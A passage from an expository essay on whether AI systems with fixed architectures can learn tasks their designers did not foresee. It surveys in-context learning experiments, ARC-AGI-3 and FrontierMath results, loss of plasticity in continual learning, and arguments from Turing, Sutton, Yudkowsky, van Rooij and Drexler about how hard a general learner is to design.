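Here $E_i$ is the total squared error of rule $i$ on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. This is the best possible method for the training rules, but its answer is always a blend of them. Alternatively, the network could calculate the rule from the examples alone, by a standard method called ridge regression:

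$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y ,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far, $y$ lists their results and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression needs no list of rules and works just as well for new ones.

With up to about 64 training rules, the networks behaved like the memorizing method and did badly on new rules. With more rules, their predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, training on more examples of each rule made a network rely more on its list of training rules. Above that threshold, more examples of the same rules brought the network closer to ridge regression, so it got better at new rules.

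Training produced the general method in networks above the threshold, even though memorizing the list would have given them a slightly smaller training error on the researchers' objective. The threshold rose slowly, from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ rules as the length of a rule went from 8 numbers to 32, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially with length. A network can therefore learn the general method without training on rules from every part of that space.

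The test tasks are less new than Raventós and colleagues' phrase "fundamentally new" suggests. Each is a list of eight numbers drawn from the same distribution as the training rules. The researchers had prepared the network for this class of tasks, though they trained it on only a tiny fraction of the class.

### Learning to learn from scrambled digits

A harder test is to change the data as well as the rule. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by mixing up the pixel values at random and shuffling the labels. The scrambled 3s might be labelled 7 in one task and 0 in another. The transformer read a series of labelled pictures from one task and had to label the next picture.

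When the researchers trained it on few tasks, the transformer memorized them and gained nothing from the examples in its input. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, but this did not help with new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks, a large enough transformer learned from examples of new tasks too, even when the pictures came from a different collection. The table shows how often it labelled the hundredth picture correctly after seeing 99 labelled ones, alongside the results for ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights after each of the same 99 examples. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

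| Pictures | Frozen transformer trained on scrambled digits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| House numbers | 14.6% | 10.2% |
| Colour photographs | 19.4% | 14.8% |

This result bears on the constructivist's claim that an unforeseen task may need a new method of learning. A fixed learning rule produced a second way of learning, stored in the weights, that worked better than gradient descent when there were few examples. Nobody wrote this second method, and the network did not have to reprogram itself to get it.

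The transformer did poorly on photographs. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the pictures through another network that had already trained on photographs, accuracy rose to about 45%, a large gain that came from knowledge people had chosen to supply. The transformer also accepts only the input size and number of labels it trained with. It did not reliably learn the general method either. Training often stalled, in one case for about 35,000 steps, until the researchers removed the delay by using the same labelling for part of every batch.

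### Outside the trained families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested where in-context learning breaks down. They trained a transformer on two families of functions, straight lines and sine waves. Given a few points, it could identify the family and continue the line or wave accurately. They then gave it points from tilted waves, made by adding a line and a sine wave. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave contributed most of the sum, but when both contributed a lot, its predictions were erratic and did not fit the points it had just read.

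A network trained only on linear rules in which 2 of 20 coefficients were non-zero also did badly when all 20 were non-zero. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on how much the training data covers than on any general ability of the network.

With only two families in training, the tilted wave doesn't show what a network with wider training would do. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varied the width of training directly. Each rule was a list of ten numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 in ten-dimensional space. The networks trained only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction. When that angle was at most about 120°, they did well inside the training range and worse outside it. When it was larger, they did about equally well everywhere, including on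 arrows pointing almost exactly opposite to the fixed direction.

In ten dimensions, about 94% of arrows lie within 120° of any given direction, because most are nearly at right angles to it. With noisy results, the networks needed a range of about 135°, which includes more than 99%. So the networks generalized fully only when their training range covered nearly all directions. But networks trained within 45°, which covers less than 1% of all directions, had some success outside their range. They also handled shorter arrows, though every arrow in training had the same length.

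The researchers trained another 480 networks with different ranges and numbers of rules. Networks trained on few rules memorized them. Networks trained on many similar rules could learn new ones, but only within the training range. Networks succeeded outside that range only when their training rules were both numerous and varied. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that a threshold in the number of tasks also exists when the training tasks are unevenly distributed, and that this threshold does not depend on which tasks the test contains.

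Testing whether networks can combine familiar steps in new ways is difficult, because a new sequence of steps may amount to an old task. For example, adding 2 and then 3 gives the same result as adding 3 and then 2. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that many reported successes by networks that answer directly may come from how people built the benchmarks.

The evidence is better for networks that write out intermediate steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), transformers had to follow a chain of links to its end, and training rewarded them only for the final answer. They learned to follow the chain one link at a time, and then solved every test case, including cases more complex than any in training. This worked only because the training data included some easy cases. Without those, a network that starts by guessing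 would almost never get a reward to learn from.

### Why the general method appears, and whether it lasts

The memorizing method has a lower training error, so it's odd that networks ever learn anything else. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between error and complexity. Their formula for the odds of the two methods is

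$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{general})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\,\beta}-K_G^{\,\beta}\big).$$

$N$ is the amount of training and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing method's error is. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the Kolmogorov complexities of the two methods, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. Early in training, $N$ is small, so the second term outweighs the first and the simpler, general method prevails. As training continues, the first term grows and can overtake the second. More training tasks delay this because they make the list to memorize longer. After fitting only three numbers ($\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$), the researchers could predict their transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including for amounts of training and numbers of tasks they had not used in the fit.

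This supports the idea that a preference for simplicity helps a learner with tasks it was not prepared for. The preference was weaker in wider networks, which memorized more. Raventós and colleagues had also found a lower threshold in a small transformer, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. More capacity can therefore make a network less general if the variety of its training tasks stays the same.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing without fitting any numbers. In their artificial language, every document is about one of $D$ topics, and a topic is just a set of frequencies for the $K$ words in the vocabulary. Each document has $T$ words. A network can predict the next word with a rule that works for any topic. If word $a$ has occurred $C_a$ times among the first $t$ words, the rule gives it probability

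$$\frac{C_a+1}{t+K}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that appeared three times in the first eight words gets a probability of 4/40, or 10%. A specialized network would instead learn the $D$ topics and infer which one the document is about. Its predictions would be more accurate for those topics and less accurate for any other.

Learning the general rule takes about $K^2/(2TG)$ documents, where $K$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, $T$ is the number of words per document, and $G$ measures how much better the rule is than blind guessing. This number doesn't depend on the number of topics, $D$. Specialization starts at about $DK/T$ documents, so it comes later when there are more topics. Small transformers matched both predictions. With a 32-word vocabulary, 512 topics and 128 words per document, specialization starts at around 128 documents, and the network then gets worse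 at new topics.

The studies disagree about what happens when training continues much longer. Raventós and colleagues saw no return to memorizing above the threshold, even with four times as much training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drift back to memorizing at high diversity too, although by their formula this could take almost forever. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that specialization is inevitable as the data grows, unless something limits the network's size or training.

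All three studies kept the number of tasks fixed while adding data, whereas the text companies add tends to bring new subjects. In Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, the outcome depends on the ratio of training words to the numbers needed to describe every topic, $NT/DK$ (where $N$ is now the number of documents). This ratio need not rise if the variety of topics grows as fast as the amount of text. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in ordinary text, as Raventós and colleagues admit, so it's hard to say which side of the threshold a language model is on. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, also cautions that the results on task diversity come from narrow settings and that wider training data does not automatically give a network structure.

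In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They found separate subcircuits for memorizing and for generalizing. The architecture and learning rule allowed both, and the training conditions determined which one developed. Whether a fixed architecture can handle unforeseen tasks therefore also depends on its training data. The designers did not have to foresee the new tasks, but they did have to supply enough variety in training.

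### Unfamiliar games

Large models have had far more varied training than these small transformers, so they should do better on new tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with simple turn-based games on a grid. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal by trial and error and then reach it. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so it measures how efficiently a system learns a game as well as whether it finishes.

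When the benchmark was released, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper on it. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. Each score comes from a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records instead of cutting them off. The table gives Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished.

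| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

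Astra's success seems to be due partly to the harness its designers built. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points. But the headline goes too far, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of help with memory and reached only 38.3%, admittedly on a different set of games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* supports the headline better, reporting that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness and 30.16% officially. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, though, and is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests.

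OpenAI's two settings give the model a working memory, which helps with almost any long task, and OpenAI also uses them in its ordinary products. Neither setting contains any information about a game. The model learned how the games worked, whereas the puzzle program ANALOGY relied on an answer its developer had supplied.

The lower score does reveal a weakness, though. OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Astra took notes, as a person who kept losing track would, and ARC Prize found them unusually precise, with a compact algebra of the model's own for tracking objects and planning moves. But it lost more than a third of its score. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

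ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, another to handle combat, a third to predict the patrols, and a fourth to check those predictions against what happened. Astra was making new tools for the problem as it worked, much as the constructivists want a system to do, although its weights were frozen and it did not change itself.

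With OpenAI's context management, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage over machines in this kind of efficiency. If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet proposes, this result is better evidence of intelligence than the number of games solved.

But the games were only partly unforeseen. OpenAI's developers had not seen the hidden games, but they had known the format for months and could look at 25 public games. A developer can make thousands of similar games for a model to practise on, and nobody can tell from a score whether this happened. This matters because, as the small transformers show, enough varied practice within a class of tasks can be all a network needs to handle new tasks in that class. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and goals and do not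 represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game that was not built as a benchmark and was released after the model's training data ended. Nobody could have trained the model on that game, but it is a sequel, and there is plenty of writing about the original.

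### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are the kind of test Roitblat's argument calls for, since a model cannot have seen the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, whose website listed 652 such problems as open in August 2026, picked the ones he thought hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a leading journal.

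An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can run programs, keep notes, delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access or human help. GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%).

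The number of conjectures solved by anyone has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The total of 17 can't be compared with Astra's two, because it includes work by anyone, with any budget. A collection of successful proofs also doesn't show how many attempts failed.

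Two proofs is a low score, but even one would be important. In Epoch AI's tests, no person supplied the decisive idea, and a program verified the proofs. The models' training data ended no later than June 2026, before anyone had published a solution. Sceptics who say that a fixed network can only repeat insights from its training text have to explain these proofs some other way. They could still argue that the proofs recombine published techniques, which is hard to rule out with so many papers available, but most human proofs do that too.

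Developers foresaw the task but not the solutions, as with AlphaZero's chess. They know that people will ask their models for proofs in Lean, and a proof checker provides perfect feedback for training. The 66 failures are little evidence of the limits of fixed architectures, because mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either. A successful proof of an open problem shows that a system can solve difficult problems within a familiar class of tasks. It is weaker evidence of how well the system would handle a new class, which ARC-AGI-3 tests better.

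### Networks that stop being able to learn

All the systems so far had frozen weights during the test. Thórisson considers it essential that a system learn while in use, and the obvious way to achieve this is to leave the learning rule running. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that standard networks trained this way gradually lose the ability to learn. Their paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, describes a network that learned thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring it to distinguish a new pair of object types in photographs. It classified about 89% of test pictures correctly on early tasks but only about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the same as a network with no hidden layers.

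The later pairs were no harder than the early ones, so the network had become worse at learning. This is different from forgetting what it had learned before. Many of its units had stopped responding to any input, and its weights had grown large, so further training changed little.

The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, is to keep renewing the units that the network hardly uses. The method keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer, and from time to time it gives a low-scoring unit new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does, and protects the unit from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning new pairs without the decline.

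Both sides of the dispute can use this experiment. It shows that a learning rule can work well on every task its designers try and still fail in the long run, as Orseau feared hand-built systems would. People had to diagnose the fault and write a new rule because the network could not, and a constructivist would say that a general system should be able to do this itself. But the new rule that fixed the problem is also fixed in form. It resets weights but never changes the number of units, the pattern of connections or its own instructions. The failure therefore counts against one learning rule, not against fixed learning rules in general.

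Continual learning also involves combining new knowledge with old. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested this on transformers that had learned to combine two facts. For instance, naming the capital of the country where Anna was born requires recalling the country and then its capital. Some of the networks had gone through "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training data and only after much more training begins to get new combinations right.

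The researchers then continued training with new facts. If the new fact belonged in the first step (where Anna was born), the networks could often use it straight away. If it belonged in the second (a country's capital), they got the first step right but failed at the second. They needed another round of grokking, or many more examples that used the new fact, to get both right. The networks had learned a procedure for combining facts, but its second step worked only for facts from the original training. So updating the weights can store a new fact without making it usable wherever it is relevant.

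### Memory in place of new weights

ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a system with frozen weights could often avoid these problems by keeping what it learns in memory. Astra learned unfamiliar games without any change to its weights, and its score depended heavily on how much it could carry over from one move to the next. Notes also have an advantage over weights, because a model can use a written fact in either step of an argument without needing thousands of examples to connect that fact to the rest of its knowledge.

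Kirsch and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this. They compared several kinds of network and found that the amount of memory available during a task predicted in-context learning performance better than the number of weights did. A learner has to store its progress somewhere. Gradient descent, they point out, stores it in the weights it adjusts, and a transformer can store it in the text it has read.

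Memory doesn't help, however, if the network can't use what is in it. In the experiments by Goddard and colleagues, each rule consisted of ten numbers, and the networks saw fifty examples. Without noise, ten examples are enough to calculate the rule exactly. The networks with narrow training had all the information they needed but still got rules outside their range wrong, because they had not learned a procedure that would work there. More varied training fixed this problem, which more examples in the input would not have done.

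The amount of information a model can take in through its input is also limited. Conventional training can use millions of examples, while the computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the length of its input. Summaries make room but discard details, and nobody can be sure in advance which details will matter. A frozen model with good notes could probably learn the rules of a new game or the habits of a new employer. It is much less likely to learn something like a new sense, which requires many small adjustments that nobody can write down. Learning that requires changing the weights, which a fixed learning rule can do as long as the rule keeps working.

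## Whether a general learner is harder to design than narrow systems

Even if a fixed learner can master tasks its designers did not foresee, people still have to design it. Constructivists doubt that they can do this by hand. Others think a general learner would be easier to design than all the narrow systems it could replace. The two sides often have different kinds of difficulty in mind.

The length of a design is the amount of code or other detail that people have to specify. The effort of finding a design includes the work on all the designs people try and abandon. Training takes computing time and data, and each additional task takes some work, even if only writing a prompt. A design that needs little of one of these may need a lot of another. For example, Levin search is short to specify but could need $10^{33}$ steps to find a program of only 100 bits.

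The figures in this table are purely illustrative.

| | One general learner | Separate narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| Length of design | 10,000 lines of code in all | 20,000 lines per task |
| Finding the design | £60 million in all | £2 million per task |
| Training | £30 million in all | £1 million per task |
| Adapting it to a task | £0.1 million per task | nothing further |
| **Total for 1 task** | **£90.1 million** | **£3 million** |
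| **Total for 100 tasks** | **£100 million** | **£300 million** |

Here the general learner has less code even for one task, but it costs 30 times as much. It becomes cheaper at the 32nd task, but only if a single training run is enough for every task. If the learner needed a new run for each task, as AlphaZero did for each game, 100 tasks would cost £3,070 million and the narrow systems would always be cheaper.

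The table also depends on somebody having a list of the tasks. When an unforeseen task comes up, people have to notice the need and build a narrow system for it. A general learner can start at once if it can learn the task.

### Turing's child machine

Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly to save work. He guessed that a program of about $10^9$ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would be enough for a machine to pass as human in a written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would have needed fifty years, even if they discarded nothing.

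Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Programmers would then have to write only this small mechanism and could leave the rest to training. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. People would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He thought it would be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help, whereas evolution depends on random mutations.

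Turing also saw that training could be very slow if the teacher could only reward or punish. The amount of information the pupil received could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so learning a poem by heart would take a great many guesses. He wanted the teacher to have another way to communicate, such as a language for giving instructions. He left open whether the machine should start out as simple as possible or with a complete system of logic built in.

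### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, favours building very little human knowledge into AI systems. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make good use of computing power eventually beat methods based on human knowledge of a subject. In his view, researchers usually design for the computing power they have, and knowledge of the subject helps them at first but complicates their programs. When computing gets cheaper, a simpler program that can use more search or learning overtakes theirs.

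Computer chess is one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on massive search. Search and learning from self-play later succeeded in Go as well. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that ideas about space, objects or symmetry are too complex for people to write down, and that designers should build in only methods that let a system discover them.

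*Bitter lesson*, an encyclopaedia article, describes two later tests. One examined 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference and found that the field had largely followed Sutton's principles. This is weak support, since researchers may follow principles because they are fashionable. The other is better evidence because it compared performance. It found that general techniques for stabilizing a network's training improved reinforcement learning much more than techniques specific to that field.

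Sutton's history shows that a general *method* can spare people from finding a new design for each subject. It doesn't show that one general *system* takes less effort to design than several narrow ones. The 1997 chess computer used special hardware and could not play Go, and the speech recognizers could not play chess. Designers also continue to build in some knowledge. Sutton notes that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same operation at every position in an image, and certain other assumptions about which changes to a picture leave its content the same.

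### The inventor's paradox

Thórisson has invoked what the mathematician George Pólya called the inventor's paradox, that a more ambitious plan may have a better chance of success. Suppose somebody wants to prove that

$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots+\frac1{n^2}<2$$

however many terms there are. The obvious method is to assume that the sum so far is below 2 and then add the next term. This fails, because the next term might take the sum past 2. It is easier to prove the stronger claim that the sum is at most $2-1/n$. With one more term, this limit rises by $1/n-1/(n+1)$, which is more than the new term, $1/(n+1)^2$. So the sum can never overtake the limit.

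A general program can be shorter than a narrow one. A routine that sorts a list of any length takes a few lines of code, while a table with the right rearrangement for every order of ten items would have 3,628,800 entries.

But somebody has to think of $2-1/n$, and most stronger claims are either harder to prove or false. The paradox therefore gives designers a reason to look for a general solution, but no assurance that they will find one. It also doesn't favour self-programming, since the general solution could equally be a fixed learning rule.

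### The genome as a short design

The human genome is good evidence that a general learner can have a short design. It contains about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits in about 775 megabytes.

The genome's 775 megabytes are far too little for a wiring diagram of the brain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, gives figures of a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between them. Specifying which neuron a synapse leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full list would be roughly 600,000 times as long as the genome. The genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain, and experience determines much of the remaining detail. The 775 megabytes are not quite the whole design, because the genome needs a living cell to read it, but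 they also have to describe the rest of the body.

One possible explanation is that the brain reuses the same design many times. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky calls it very plausible that most of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is "doing more or less the same thing". He would therefore expect that if engineers reproduced human vision the way the brain does it, their method would also work for much else.

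A short design may still have been extremely hard to find. Evolution took more than three billion years and an enormous number of organisms to produce intelligence, and the length of the genome does not reflect how long that search was. But evolution was not directed toward intelligence, so its slowness is only a rough guide to how long engineers would need.

Constructivists can also point out that a brain rewires itself as it learns, so it is not a general learner with a fixed architecture. Their opponents can reply that the genome, which contains the rules of growth, stays almost the same throughout a person's life. Both descriptions are accurate. The genome supports the claim that a short, unchanging set of rules can produce a general learner, but it doesn't show that those rules could work without changing the wiring.

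### Many interdependent parts

In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky nevertheless argues mainly that general intelligence is hard to design. He describes the mind as a "supersystem" of many subsystems, most of which do internal jobs that the others depend on. He observes that a person without a heart stops functioning, rather than just becoming less efficient. Similarly, a designer who leaves out one essential part of a mind may get nothing useful from the rest.

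Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary population in which the eye has five parts, and each part depends on a different gene that 20% of individuals carry. Only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Evolution can build such an organ only if each new part is useful with the parts already there. Engineers can plan ahead and add several parts at once, which he considers a great advantage. He therefore expects them to begin with a primitive general intelligence and improve it, but he warns that even the primitive version would need a lot of machinery.

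He blames earlier failures in AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle will explain intelligence. In his view, a neural network is generic because people can train it on many different problems, but that does not make it general. He compares knowing that neurons produce intelligence to knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms, which doesn't tell anyone how to build one. He also warns against leaving out parts of the human design that look unimportant. For instance, the brain region for recognizing faces may also let people become expert at telling apart other things that look alike.

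Language models are strong evidence that designers don't have to work out all these parts themselves. A transformer repeats a few simple operations many times, and nobody writes separate modules for grammar, arithmetic and planning. But Yudkowsky may still be right that intelligence is a complex system of interdependent parts, because training may create such a system even when the designers wrote only a short program. Gibson and colleagues found that training small transformers can produce separate subcircuits for different jobs.

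Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, took a position between these two in the conversation that Open Philanthropy published. He guessed that the easiest route to general intelligence was "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms. Current AI products often combine a language model with ordinary programs such as search engines, though their generality comes mostly from the model.

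### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues go much further than Yudkowsky in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim to have proved that nobody can build human-like AI from data in a feasible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The aim is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that satisfies

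$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal D_n}[A(s)\in B_s]\ge\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n).$$

$\mathcal D_n$ is the source of the examples, $s$ is a situation that takes $n$ bits to describe, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The left-hand side is how often the program does something human-like. The fraction is how often it would do so by choosing at random, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the required improvement, which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of $1/n$. For example, if 4 out of 1,000 behaviours suit each situation, chance is 0.4%, and a program that is right 0.41% of the time could be good enough when $n$ is 100. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

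The proof uses a different problem. Somebody receives strings of bits, each with the label 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. It sounds easy to tell which, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so it has no efficient solution if, as most computer scientists believe, NP-hard problems have none. If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, however, it would provide a solution:

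1. Give the method the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
2. Test the program it produces on new strings.
3. Repeat this enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program beats chance, conclude that the labels follow a rule. Otherwise, conclude that they don't.

Since no efficient solution exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists either.

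Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the first step. The strings and labels can come from almost any source and need not resemble human behaviour, so a method that learns human behaviour might fail on them without contradiction. The proof works only if Ingenia's method has to learn from every source that an efficient program could generate, which is far more than building human-like AI requires.

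Guerzhoy shows how much this assumption matters by replacing human behaviour with photographs in the proof. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks have classified successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

The theorem establishes that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program can produce. Computer scientists have accepted this since the 1980s. For example, a label computed from a secret key with a good encryption method looks random to anyone without the key. Like Legg's theorem, this result concerns a learner that has to handle every case.

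Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm in their heads, because working memory is small. A defender might claim that they can, and argue that human behaviour is therefore almost this varied. But people usually need pen and paper, and learning becomes easier if the examples include their written steps. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, failure to learn is unsurprising and not very interesting.

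Van Rooij and colleagues say that the real task must be harder than Ingenia's, because they gave her perfect data and a very low standard of success. But they also made her task harder by letting the data come from any source, so their result does not set a lower limit on the real difficulty. To repair the proof, they would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and prove that this behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, since a learner whose preferences happen to suit human behaviour can learn it well. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that such a learner exists.

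A repaired proof would not help constructivists, because Ingenia may use any method, including a program that rewrites itself. The proof would also apply only to imitating people. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, and a machine could likewise solve many kinds of problem without behaving like a person.

### Drexler's many services

Another way to avoid designing one general learner is to automate the production of narrow ones. K. Eric Drexler proposes this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) under the name "comprehensive AI services". In his proposal, general intelligence belongs to a collection of systems that each provide a bounded service, such as translation. Some of these services develop new ones when new tasks come up, without any system having to modify itself.

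Drexler argues that broad abilities are best built from well-focused ones, and that a single general agent would be more complex than a collection of focused systems. He also distinguishes learning from competence, since a translation system, for example, can translate well without continuing to learn. He expects self-modifying agents to become less useful as they become easier to build, because by the time people could build them, other services would already do the same work.

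Drexler's proposal keeps the narrow systems in the table but makes each one much cheaper. If an automated developer cost £90 million and then built each system for £0.1 million, 100 tasks would cost £100 million, the same as with the general learner. Dividing the work this way can also make each part easier to test.

However, the automated developer would have to understand tasks that nobody had foreseen, so it would need to be general itself. Drexler's proposal still leaves the difficulty of designing something general, but it shows that the general part doesn't have to rewrite itself or do every job directly. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it wrote its own set of programs for the ARC-AGI-3 maze game.

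Combining the services could also be difficult. Moving a hospital to a new building involves medicine, transport and staff rotas, and good plans for each could still add up to a bad plan overall. Some service would have to detect the conflicts, and its designers could not list them all in advance. Van Rooij and colleagues make a related objection, that building a mind in parts is feasible only if building the whole is. Their claim about feasibility relies on their flawed theorem, but they are right to take into account the difficulty of putting the parts together.

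### Chess programs since AlphaZero

AlphaZero's designers did not have to write down any strategy, which saved them the years of work that chess programmers had put into Stockfish. But training took a lot of computing power. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialized processors just to generate the practice games. The trained network was also slow, so AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

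Stockfish's developers then adopted learned evaluation. In 2020 they added a small neural network for scoring positions. It used a design that Yu Nasu had invented in 2018 for computer shogi, which runs quickly on ordinary processors. By 2024 they had removed all the hand-written scoring. Stockfish has won most of the major computer championships since 2020, so a specialized program is again the strongest.

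Sutton was right that learning would replace hand-written chess knowledge. But specialization still helped in other ways, because a program that only plays chess can use a network and search procedure suited to chess. This extra design work can be worthwhile for a single task that many people care about.

### General and specialized language models

In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights. About half of its training text was financial. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's general model GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions about company reports that required calculation over several turns of conversation, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and organizations.

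The result suggests that general training can help more than specialist text, even on a specialist task. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training cost, and GPT-4 may have been trained with far more computing power than the specialist model. The comparison is therefore more useful for helping a bank choose a model than for determining whether generality itself made the difference.

Two OpenAI models offer a more informative comparison. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-ioi, a model OpenAI trained further for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. OpenAI also wrote a procedure for the contest that divided each problem into parts, generated thousands of programs and used hand-written rules to choose which to submit. Under contest conditions in 2024, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about as many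 as the middle-ranking human contestant. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 396 on the same problems, enough for a gold medal, without a procedure written for the contest.

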